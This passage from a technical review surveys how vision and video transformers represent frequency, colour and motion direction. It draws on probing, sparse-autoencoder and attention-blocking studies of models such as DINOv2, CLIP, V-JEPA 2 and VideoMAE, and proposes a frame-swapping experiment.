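Other studies measure frequency across the grid of tokens instead of within the image. Cui, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HAFI-VLM*, arranged each layer's tokens by their position in the image and measured how quickly they vary from one to the next. The fastest variation this can detect is alternation between neighbouring tokens, so it doesn't directly measure detail inside a patch.

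One study compared CLIP, DINOv2 and a label-trained vision transformer, all of the Large size, on six benchmarks. In each model, the balance of low, middle and high frequencies changed from layer to layer. The pattern of change differed clearly between models, but each model's pattern was nearly the same on every benchmark, even though the benchmarks' images had very different frequencies. Further training on questions about text in photographs hardly changed these patterns.

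Cui and colleagues conclude that architecture and pretraining determine how an encoder handles frequencies. A simpler cause, the position vectors, could explain part of the stability. These vectors are the same for every image of a given size, so they add the same variation to every grid of tokens. Subtracting the average grid before measuring would show how much of the stability remains.

*Spec²R* (2026) also found a difference between models trained in different ways. It compares DeiT III, which was trained on labels, with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Over twelve blocks, DeiT III's tokens gained fine variation that didn't follow the outlines of objects, while DINO's tokens followed objects more and more closely. In the first-layer pictures described earlier, DINOv2 seemed to have the finer patterns and DeiT III the clearer ones. This comparison is loose, because DINO and DINOv2 are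 different models and variation between tokens isn't the same as detail within a patch, but it is still a good reason not to predict how later layers will look from the filters.

These studies define frequency differently, so their numbers can't be compared. But all of them found that the transformer blocks substantially change the frequency content they receive, and that the result depends on training. Kitessa and Zhao found the same rise and fall in CLIP and DINOv2 up to the last block, but Cui and colleagues found a different pattern in each model.

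Even in Kitessa and Zhao's results, CLIP and DINOv2 differ at the final step. CLIP's last projection lost no more than a random projection to the same size would. In DINOv2, the average of the final patch tokens scored 0.595, while the single token that summarises the image scored 0.508. So how a model summarises its tokens can matter as much as how it projects them.

### Features that people found in early layers

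Frequency measurements don't show what a model builds from the detail it receives. To find out, the researchers behind *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* had people label thousands of features from a label-trained vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. They extracted the features with sparse autoencoders, which resemble Olshausen and Field's sparse coding but work on tokens instead of pixels. For a token x, an autoencoder computes

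z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each entry of z is one feature. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the autoencoder has to rebuild the whole token from a few active features. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and accepted it if it explained more than 85% of the variance.

They then labelled 200 features in each layer, about 6,600 in all, by looking at the images and patches that activated each one most strongly, and sorted the features into eleven categories, such as lines, colours, textures, objects and positions. They also rated 640 pictures per layer without knowing whether each came from an autoencoder feature or a single neuron. Sixteen students with no background in the field rated pictures too. Both groups found the autoencoder features easier to interpret at every layer, though middle layers were harder than early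 and late ones.

Early layers mostly contained local patterns. One feature in the earliest layer responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner lay inside a single patch, as we would expect when patches don't overlap. Some early features responded to a particular row, column or patch, whatever the image contained. These features depend on the position vectors, so pictures of the filters can't show them.

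The researchers tested the curve detectors in the second layer with artificial images of curves at many angles. Each detector responded to its own angle, and together they covered the full circle. The researchers also used gradients to estimate how much each earlier feature affected one later detector. Colour-contrast features fed a line detector in the next layer, which fed a curve detector, which fed a detector for the upper half of a round shape. In this single traced example, later features depended on simple contrasts, which pictures of the filters alone can't establish.

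To test whether the features matter for the output, the researchers kept only the most important ones and measured how much of the model's score for the target class remained. Averaged over selections of different sizes, these features preserved 94.1% of the score in the label-trained model, 85.1% in DINOv2 and 82.3% in CLIP. Features chosen at random preserved about 30%.

Removing features that mislead the model, such as one for graffiti that contributes to "freight car", made the model better at telling real members of a class from images that merely contain something often seen with that class. Its score on a test of this ability, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.1 points.

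These results are limited evidence about the first layer. TopK keeps only the largest activations, which the patch projection doesn't do, so an early "line detector" may be a linear response with its weaker values removed. Labels based on the inputs that activate a feature most strongly can miss what it does on other inputs, and the researchers acknowledge that labelling is subjective. The tracing method also averages over tokens and leaves out the details of attention, so it doesn't show how individual attention heads contribute.

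Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) found a similar general pattern in an older study, *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* They started from noise and adjusted the image until it strongly activated one unit. Early units produced edges and textures, and later ones produced parts and whole objects. The method worked for the 3,072 hidden units of the small network in each block but gave uninterpretable images for the 768-entry queries, keys and values. They think each entry in these smaller vectors represents too many concepts, which is another reason to look at combinations of entries rather than single ones.

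They also filtered high frequencies out of the test images, and vision transformers lost noticeably less accuracy than convolutional ResNets. Because this test measures the models' final answers, it is evidence about how much the models use fine detail, whatever their filters look like.

### Contrast tests from vision science

Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, tested 45 image encoders with patterns that psychologists use on people. In the simplest tests, they compared an encoder's output for a faint Gabor pattern with its output for a plain background. They measured the difference as an angle:

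S = (1/π) arccos(F_T · F_R / (|F_T| |F_R|))

F_T is the encoder's output for the pattern, and F_R is its output for the background. S is 0 if the two outputs point in the same direction. If an encoder matched human vision, S would be the same for every pattern that people can only just detect.

None of the encoders that Cai and colleagues examined in detail matched human vision in its responses to both contrast and colour. DINOv2 was most sensitive to middle spatial frequencies, as people are, but OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, responded very inconsistently. The encoders responded less regularly to red-green and yellow-violet patterns than to grey ones. People's sensitivity shifts towards coarser patterns when the patterns are in colour, but the encoders' sensitivity did not. So a model can have Gabor-like or colour-opponent filters without its output treating contrast and colour as human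 vision does.

DINOv2 and OpenCLIP were closer to human perception when the patterns were easy to see. People judge clearly visible stripes to have about the same contrast whether fine or coarse, and the two encoders' responses were also roughly constant across stripe widths. Each cycle of the reference stripes was 12 pixels wide, narrower than a DINOv2 patch. The test compared the stripes with a plain background, so it shows that the output responds to fine stripes, but not that it records where each stripe is.

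The best match was in masking, where one pattern makes another harder to detect. Part of that match may come from measuring the change in output as an angle. Suppose the output for a plain background has length 1. A test pattern that adds 0.1 at right angles to it turns the output by 5.7 degrees. If a mask has already added 3 at right angles to both, the same test pattern turns the output by only 1.8 degrees. A purely linear layer would therefore show some masking by this measure. The use of angles can't be the whole explanation, since most of the other models didn't match the human data well.

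Cai and colleagues found that larger models, or models that do better at other tasks, weren't more like people in these tests. DINOv2 came closest overall.

### Taking the colour away

A colour-opponent filter shows that the first layer can respond to colour, but later layers may not use that response. Converting the input images to grey tests whether the whole model relies on it, because this removes the response of every purely colour-opponent filter, meaning one whose three colour weights sum to zero at each pixel. If the model's answers stay the same, those filters weren't necessary for the task.

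*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) applies this test to models that control a simulated robot from images and instructions. It compares an ordinary model with one trained on altered images to make it robust to changes in lighting. *The Shape of Events* (2026) includes a similar test for ImageNet classifiers.

| Model and task | Colour images | Grey images |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, spatial tasks, ordinary training | 81.2% | 0.0% |
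| Robot, spatial tasks, altered images | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| Robot, object tasks, ordinary training | 89.4% | 10.0% |
| Robot, object tasks, altered images | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| Baseline ImageNet classifier | 73.90% | 62.45% |

The two robot models perform almost equally well on colour images, so their ordinary scores don't show that only one of them depends on colour. The second model succeeds without colour, so the tasks don't require it. The first model still came to rely on colour, or at least on images that look like its training images. Grey images are unfamiliar to a model trained only in colour, and that alone could cause errors, so a drop in score is harder to interpret than an unchanged score.

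The same caution applies to edges. In *The Shape of Events*, the baseline classifier's accuracy was 23.70% on sketches, 10.83% on images reduced to outlines by a standard edge detector, and 3.30% on silhouettes. Edges alone were not enough for this classifier, but outline images differ so much from photographs that its low score on them doesn't show that edges are unimportant when it classifies an ordinary picture.

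Whether colour helps also depends on the question. *ColorBench* (2025) tests models that answer questions about images, keeping each question the same while changing the image's colours. Removing colour lowered accuracy on tasks that need it, but could raise accuracy on colour illusions and camouflage-like images, where colour misleads the models.

Another test compares a model's internal vectors for colour and grey versions of the same image. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) reports average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.89 for two image collections, and concludes that colour has a limited role in CLIP. But a similarity of 0.90 is an angle of about 26 degrees, which is hard to call small without knowing the typical angle between unrelated images. Even a small change in direction may change the model's answer.

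Probes for colour have a different weakness, which is that they can succeed when the image has no colour. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained probes to read an object's usual colour from a model's response to a grey image. With DINOv2, the best layer gave 43.8% accuracy, compared with 13.98% for always guessing the most common colour. The probe must have relied on other cues, such as the object's shape or identity. If a probe finds "yellow" in a later layer, the model may have recognised a banana without using its blue-yellow filters.

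## Where video models come to represent movement

Even if a video transformer's filters contain moving patterns, the direction of movement may not be easy to read from its tokens straight away. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for direction at every layer of several large models. A simple probe could read speed from early layers, but could read direction reliably only from about a third of the way through.

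### Rolling balls and impossible events

Joseph and colleagues examined two kinds of frozen model. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting internal vectors for hidden parts of a video, while VideoMAE-v2, like VideoMAE, learns by rebuilding the hidden pixels. V-JEPA 2 divides a video into tubes of 2 frames and 16 by 16 pixels, so a 16-frame clip gives eight time steps.

For the movement tests, the researchers simulated a ball rolling in a straight line across a frictionless floor, seen from above. The 392 clips combine eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions, and each lasts two thirds of a second. Another 280 clips show a ball accelerating from rest. At each layer, they averaged the tokens over all patches and time steps and trained a linear probe on the result. The direction probe predicts the sine and cosine of the angle, so that 359 degrees counts as close to 0.

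Speed and the size of the acceleration were readable from early layers, but direction was readable only from about one third of the depth. Joseph and colleagues used matched pairs of simulated videos, one of which is physically impossible because an object vanishes, changes shape or reverses its path. At about the same depth, a probe's accuracy at telling the two apart rose from about 50% (chance) to between 85% and 95% in all three sizes of V-JEPA 2. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but smaller versions did not reliably. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers and fell again towards the output.

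The paper calls this depth the "Physics Emergence Zone". Probes for detecting shuffled frames also improved there, but probes for ImageNet categories, the number of objects in a video and Something-Something actions didn't show the same pattern. The Something-Something result is surprising because some of those actions differ only in direction. Joseph and colleagues suggest that single frames or short-range cues may be enough to identify many of the actions.

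Direction and physical plausibility also seem to be represented separately, although they appear together. The two probes used dimensions that overlapped no more than randomly chosen ones would.

### Blocking attention

In this zone, some attention heads attend mostly to tokens nearby in space and time. Joseph and colleagues tested whether this local attention matters by blocking it only in these layers. The table gives some of their results for V-JEPA 2. An R² below 0 means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average.

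| Attention blocked | Direction from averaged tokens (R²) | Direction from single patches (R²) | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.72 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Patches up to 3 away | 0.95 | 0.53 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Time steps up to 1 away | 0.94 | 0.64 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both of the above | 0.14 | below 0 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Time steps up to 6 away | 0.80 | 0.24 | 50.8% | 25.6% |

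Blocking attention to nearby patches and nearby time steps together nearly eliminated the direction signal but barely changed ImageNet accuracy, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the loss. This is the best evidence that the zone's attention helps build the representation of direction.

The last row is harder to explain. With only eight time steps, blocking everything up to six steps away leaves only the first and last steps able to attend to each other, yet the probe still read direction with an R² of 0.80. Earlier layers, whose attention was intact, may already have gathered much of what the probe needs. The milder combined block could then do more damage because it feeds each token misleading content from far away, whereas a nearly complete block adds little to the token. This explanation is a guess, but the table doesn't support the simple view that direction first arises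 when these layers compare one moment with the next.

### Why moving filters and a late direction signal can coexist

The effect of averaging on a filter's responses explains most of the apparent conflict between the moving patterns in first-layer filters and the late appearance of direction.

The four-frame filter from the section on video gives 8 cos φ for stripes moving rightward, where φ depends on where the stripes start. Suppose four patches contain the same rightward stripes, with φ starting at 0 and increasing by a quarter of a cycle from each patch to the next. The responses are 8, 0, −8 and 0, which average to 0. Leftward stripes give 0 in every patch, so their average is also 0. The average therefore doesn't distinguish the two directions, although the responses in the first and third patches do.

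The same holds for any linear filter. Let W_t(u) be its weight at pixel u in frame t. If an object is equally likely to appear anywhere relative to the grid of patches, every pixel has the same average brightness m_t in frame t, whichever way the object is moving. The filter's average response is then

Σ_t m_t Σ_u W_t(u) + b

which doesn't depend on direction. In a single clip of a small ball the responses may not cancel completely, but what remains changes sign from clip to clip, and a linear probe has nothing consistent to learn. A patch projection made entirely of movement filters would fail this test.

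Speed is easier to recover after averaging than direction is, because speed has no sign. When a bright ball rolls to the right, pixels at its front edge brighten and pixels at its back edge darken by the same amount, so the changes average to zero. The same is true for every other direction of travel. The squares of these changes have a positive average, which for a round ball grows with speed and is the same in all directions. A filter that subtracts one frame from the next, followed by something like a square in the first transformer block, would therefore be enough to represent speed.

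A tube is also often too small to show which way an object is moving. If a patch contains only a straight vertical edge, an edge sliding right looks exactly like one sliding right and down. The model has to combine several patches to tell these apart, which it can't do before attention. Slow objects also move very little between two frames. If the simulated floor fills the picture, the slowest ball moves only about 1.3 pixels.

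But cancellation can't explain the whole delay. Averaging wouldn't cancel motion energy, the sum of squares that stays at 64 wherever the stripes start, and a transformer could compute it in its first block. Yet in V-JEPA 2 Large, which has 24 layers, the sharpest change comes between layers 7 and 8. So either the early blocks don't compute anything like motion energy for direction, or they compute it in a form that differs from patch to patch.

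### What probing single patches adds

An appendix to the paper supports the second possibility. Joseph and colleagues trained linear probes on single patches and found that early layers already contain signals related to direction, tied to particular locations. Probes on averaged tokens did moderately well before the zone and improved gradually, while probes on single patches did poorly at first and then improved abruptly. The claim that direction is available only from the zone onwards is therefore too strong. At the zone, the information abruptly becomes more widespread.

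In another test, a probe trained on patches from one half of the frame began to work well on the other half only after the transition, so the later layers must represent direction in a similar way across the image. A probe trained on a filter's raw response couldn't transfer like this if the response kept changing sign with position.

The ball is small and never enters most patches, so a probe on one fixed patch will usually fail until attention has brought in information from elsewhere. A low single-patch score in the early layers therefore doesn't show that the patches containing the ball lack information about its direction. Probing only those patches, at the moments when the ball crosses them, would be more informative.

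To detect impossible events, Joseph and colleagues also used probes with their own attention, which receive the separate tokens instead of their average and learn how much weight to give each one. Accuracy rose at the same depth, so averaging isn't the cause of the late rise.

### Direction in dozens of dimensions

By the end of the zone, many units in the small networks that follow attention respond to direction. Their activity is well described by

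y = β_0 + β_1 cos θ + β_2 sin θ

where θ is the direction of movement. Each unit has a preferred direction at which y peaks, and together the units cover the full circle. At the first layer, such tuning was sporadic and disorganised.

To count the dimensions that represent direction, the researchers trained a probe for direction, removed the dimensions it used, and trained another probe on what was left of the tokens. They repeated this until the probes failed. They estimate that there are 40 to 50 features for direction in the zone and up to 80 near the output.

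This method can overcount because a filter can differ from the pattern it detects. In the earlier two-pixel example, where x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, a probe for s has the weights (1, −1). Removing that dimension leaves the sum x₁ + x₂ = s + 2d, which still contains s. If s and d have equal variance, a second probe can account for a fifth of the variance of s, so the method counts two features for one light. Some of the dozens may be leftovers of this kind.

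Joseph and colleagues also tried to change the direction of motion that a probe reads from the tokens. They altered the tokens at layer 8 so that every clip should read as 90 degrees, then checked the result with a new probe trained on separate videos. The new probe's average error from the target was 82.9 degrees before the change and 11.9 degrees after they adjusted the tokens along the dimensions of 20 probes. With five probes or fewer, the error stayed above 50 degrees. The paper's main text reports an error below 0.5 degrees, but the check on separate videos is the fairer test. The new probe learned weights for 1,024 dimensions from only 103 videos, so its weights were loosely determined, which may have made the direction of motion look harder to change than it is. Even so, the result is a reason not to expect one filter or one direction in the tokens to stand for "moving right".

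### Do other models show the same rise?

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reproduces the mid-depth pattern in V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-Large. It also probes three video diffusion models at every block and noise level. Physical information was easiest to read at block 22 of WAN-1.3B, block 21 of CogVideoX-2B and block 17 of LTX-2B. These are the blocks where accuracy peaks, so they don't show whether it also starts to rise a third of the way through these models.

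The sharp transition may be a property of large models or of particular training methods. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) tests a 12-layer VideoMAE with a probe that judges whether events are possible, and reports that the probe's performance plateaus across the early and middle layers, with a peak at layer 5. Joseph and colleagues also found no reliable rise in their smaller VideoMAE-v2 models.

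Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, testing V-JEPA, VideoMAE and LTX-Video, a video generator, on two benchmarks. One of these, IntPhys2, groups its clips into scenes with two possible and two impossible events, and a model passes a scene only if it ranks both possible clips above both impossible ones. Random ranking passes one scene in six. For V-JEPA 2, a small nonlinear probe passed 16% of scenes a quarter of the way through the model, which is chance level, and 54.2% three quarters of the way through. That fits a rise somewhere between those points, but Punzo and colleagues probed only four depths, so they can't locate it more closely.

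The kind of probe mattered at least as much as the depth. The second benchmark, MVP, consists of pairs of similar videos with opposite answers. A linear probe on V-JEPA got both videos right in 47.5% of pairs, while a probe that could compare tokens across time got both right in 95.0%. VideoMAE had the highest score on IntPhys2, 73.9%, so neither training method is consistently better.

Punzo and colleagues tested whether the probes depended on movement by shuffling the frames or repeating one frame for the whole clip. On MVP, shuffling lowered the nonlinear probes' scores by 25 to 48 points, and repeating one frame lowered them by 58 to 87. On IntPhys2, repeating one frame always lowered scores, but shuffling did not change the scores of two of V-JEPA 2.1's three probes. Those two probes depended on having several frames but not on their order, so a probe for "intuitive physics" evidently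 does not have to be a probe for movement. The test set has only 51 scenes, however, so small effects could go unnoticed.

### When position gives away direction

In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) found a more basic problem with probes for direction. They made a reversed, a half-speed and a mirrored copy of each of 1,200 Something-Something clips, then tested whether linear probes could distinguish originals from copies, or leftward from rightward movement. Chance accuracy was 50%.

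| Encoder | Direction of movement | Time direction | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 (Large) | 98.8% | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| VideoMAE | 95.7% | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| SigLIP | 97.4% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| ViCLIP | 97.5% | 56.9% | 70.3% |

SigLIP is an image model that processes each frame separately, so none of its filters can respond to movement. Its probe still identified the direction of movement almost perfectly. Kim and colleagues point out that the object's position at the first time step was enough to solve the task. An object that moves right tends to start on the left, and mirroring the clip also mirrors its starting point.

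Time direction is a better test, since a clip and its reversal contain the same frames. SigLIP's 65.3% must come from the order of its tokens, because reversal doesn't change what any frame's tokens contain. VideoMAE did no better, although its tube filters can compare frames. So a first layer that can compare frames doesn't guarantee that time direction will be easy to read from later layers.

Kim and colleagues also measured how consistently reversal changes the tokens. With d as half the difference between a clip's tokens and those of its reversal, matched by position, they computed

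κ = ‖average of d‖² / average of ‖d‖²

which is 1 if every clip changes in the same way and about 0.001 for random changes. Reversal changed VideoMAE's tokens far more than V-JEPA's, in proportion to how much the tokens normally vary (0.50 against 0.06). But κ was only 0.003 for VideoMAE, against 0.037 for V-JEPA. VideoMAE's tokens are highly sensitive to the order of frames, in a way that differs from clip to clip and so nearly averages out, much like the responses of a movement filter.

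The starting-position shortcut doesn't apply to the rolling balls, because Joseph and colleagues drew the starting positions at random for every combination of direction and speed. But at four of the seven speeds, the last frame alone is enough to tell whether a ball is rolling left or right. At 4 metres a second, for example, the ball travels 2.5 metres between the first frame and the last. Since it starts within 2 metres of the centre along each axis, it always ends on the side it was rolling towards.

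V-JEPA 2 gets information about position through attention, not from position vectors added to its tokens at the start. Some of the late rise in information about direction could therefore be a late rise in information about position. Adding a reversed copy of every ball clip would help separate the two, since the ball would then pass through the same positions in both directions.

A model may also fail to use information that a probe can read, as Qwen3.8 did with the small shapes. In *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026), a linear probe read the direction of movement with 99.8% accuracy from the image encoder of a model that answers questions about videos, and with 96.5% accuracy after the step that passes the encoder's output to the language model. The language model still failed to use this information. Kim and colleagues found the same for relative speed. A probe read it from V-JEPA's output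 with 86.7% accuracy, but a language model trained on captions and ordinary questions answered no better than chance.

### Sparse autoencoders on video

Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each token from a few active features, could show what video models represent without a researcher choosing in advance which property to look for. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, applied them to VideoMAE and to the image model DINOv2. They describe features for scenes and objects, such as flat surfaces, and features that correlate with actions. One DINOv2 feature was active on the hand in clips of people pushing something off a table. DINOv2 processes one frame at a time, so this feature must respond to how a pushing hand looks rather than to its movement.

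The autoencoder's features also flickered. The correlation from one frame to the next was 0.435 for DINOv2's original vectors and 0.277 for the autoencoder's features. The autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest features for each token, so a tiny change in the image can replace one feature with another, and a flickering feature is not good evidence of movement.

Adding a training term that rewards similar features in neighbouring frames raised the correlation slightly, to 0.299. Setting this version's ten most heavily weighted features to zero cut a probe's accuracy at naming actions from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random features had no such effect. The probe therefore relies on those features, but this result again doesn't establish whether the model does.

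*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) looked for features of V-JEPA 2 that become active when someone wearing a camera changes an object, for instance by cutting it. Of the ten features whose activation rose most around the moment of change, five had a recognisable theme. The clearest responded to a hand repositioning an object it was holding.

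The features' peak activity was at most weakly correlated with the moment of change (never above 0.15 in size for any feature), even though these themes sound like movement. From the evidence, Tjitrahardja thinks the features more likely represent local visual arrangements of hands and objects, but didn't test whether removing them changes anything. Neither study looked for features selective for direction, or traced a feature back to the first layer.

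### The experiment nobody seems to have done

To find out whether a model uses its moving filters, one would alter only the direction-selective part of the first layer and measure what the model loses. For tubes of two frames, this is surprisingly easy. Let W_0 and W_1 be a filter's two images and x_0 and x_1 the two frames of a tube. With S = (W_0 + W_1)/2 and D = (W_1 − W_0)/2, the response is

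S·(x_0 + x_1) + D·(x_1 − x_0)

leaving out the constant. S responds to what the frames have in common and D to what changes. Deleting D would remove every comparison within the tube, including those that help with speed. Changing the sign of D does less damage. It reverses the direction that each filter prefers and leaves its response to still scenes exactly as it was.

Changing that sign is the same as swapping W_0 and W_1, which is the same as swapping the two frames of every tube, so there is no need to edit the model. Feeding it the frames in the order 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4 and so on reverses the movement within each tube but keeps the tubes in their original order. If a direction probe's prediction then reverses, the model relies on its first-layer filters, and if the prediction stays the same, the model relies on comparing one time step with the next.

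The jerky video could also disrupt the model for unrelated reasons. A good control would instead swap frames across the borders between tubes, giving 0, 2, 1, 4, 3 and so on. This video is about as jerky, but the frames within each tube stay in chronological order. One could compare the two orders on Kinetics, where direction hardly matters, and on Something-Something, where it does. One could then retrain the later layers to see whether they can compensate for the change.

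No published study appears to have done this. Joseph and colleagues altered attention but did not change the filters. Punzo and colleagues' shuffling disturbed the order within and between tubes at the same time. The comparison of first layers in *JVT* comes closest, but separating the spatial and temporal steps doesn't remove moving patterns.
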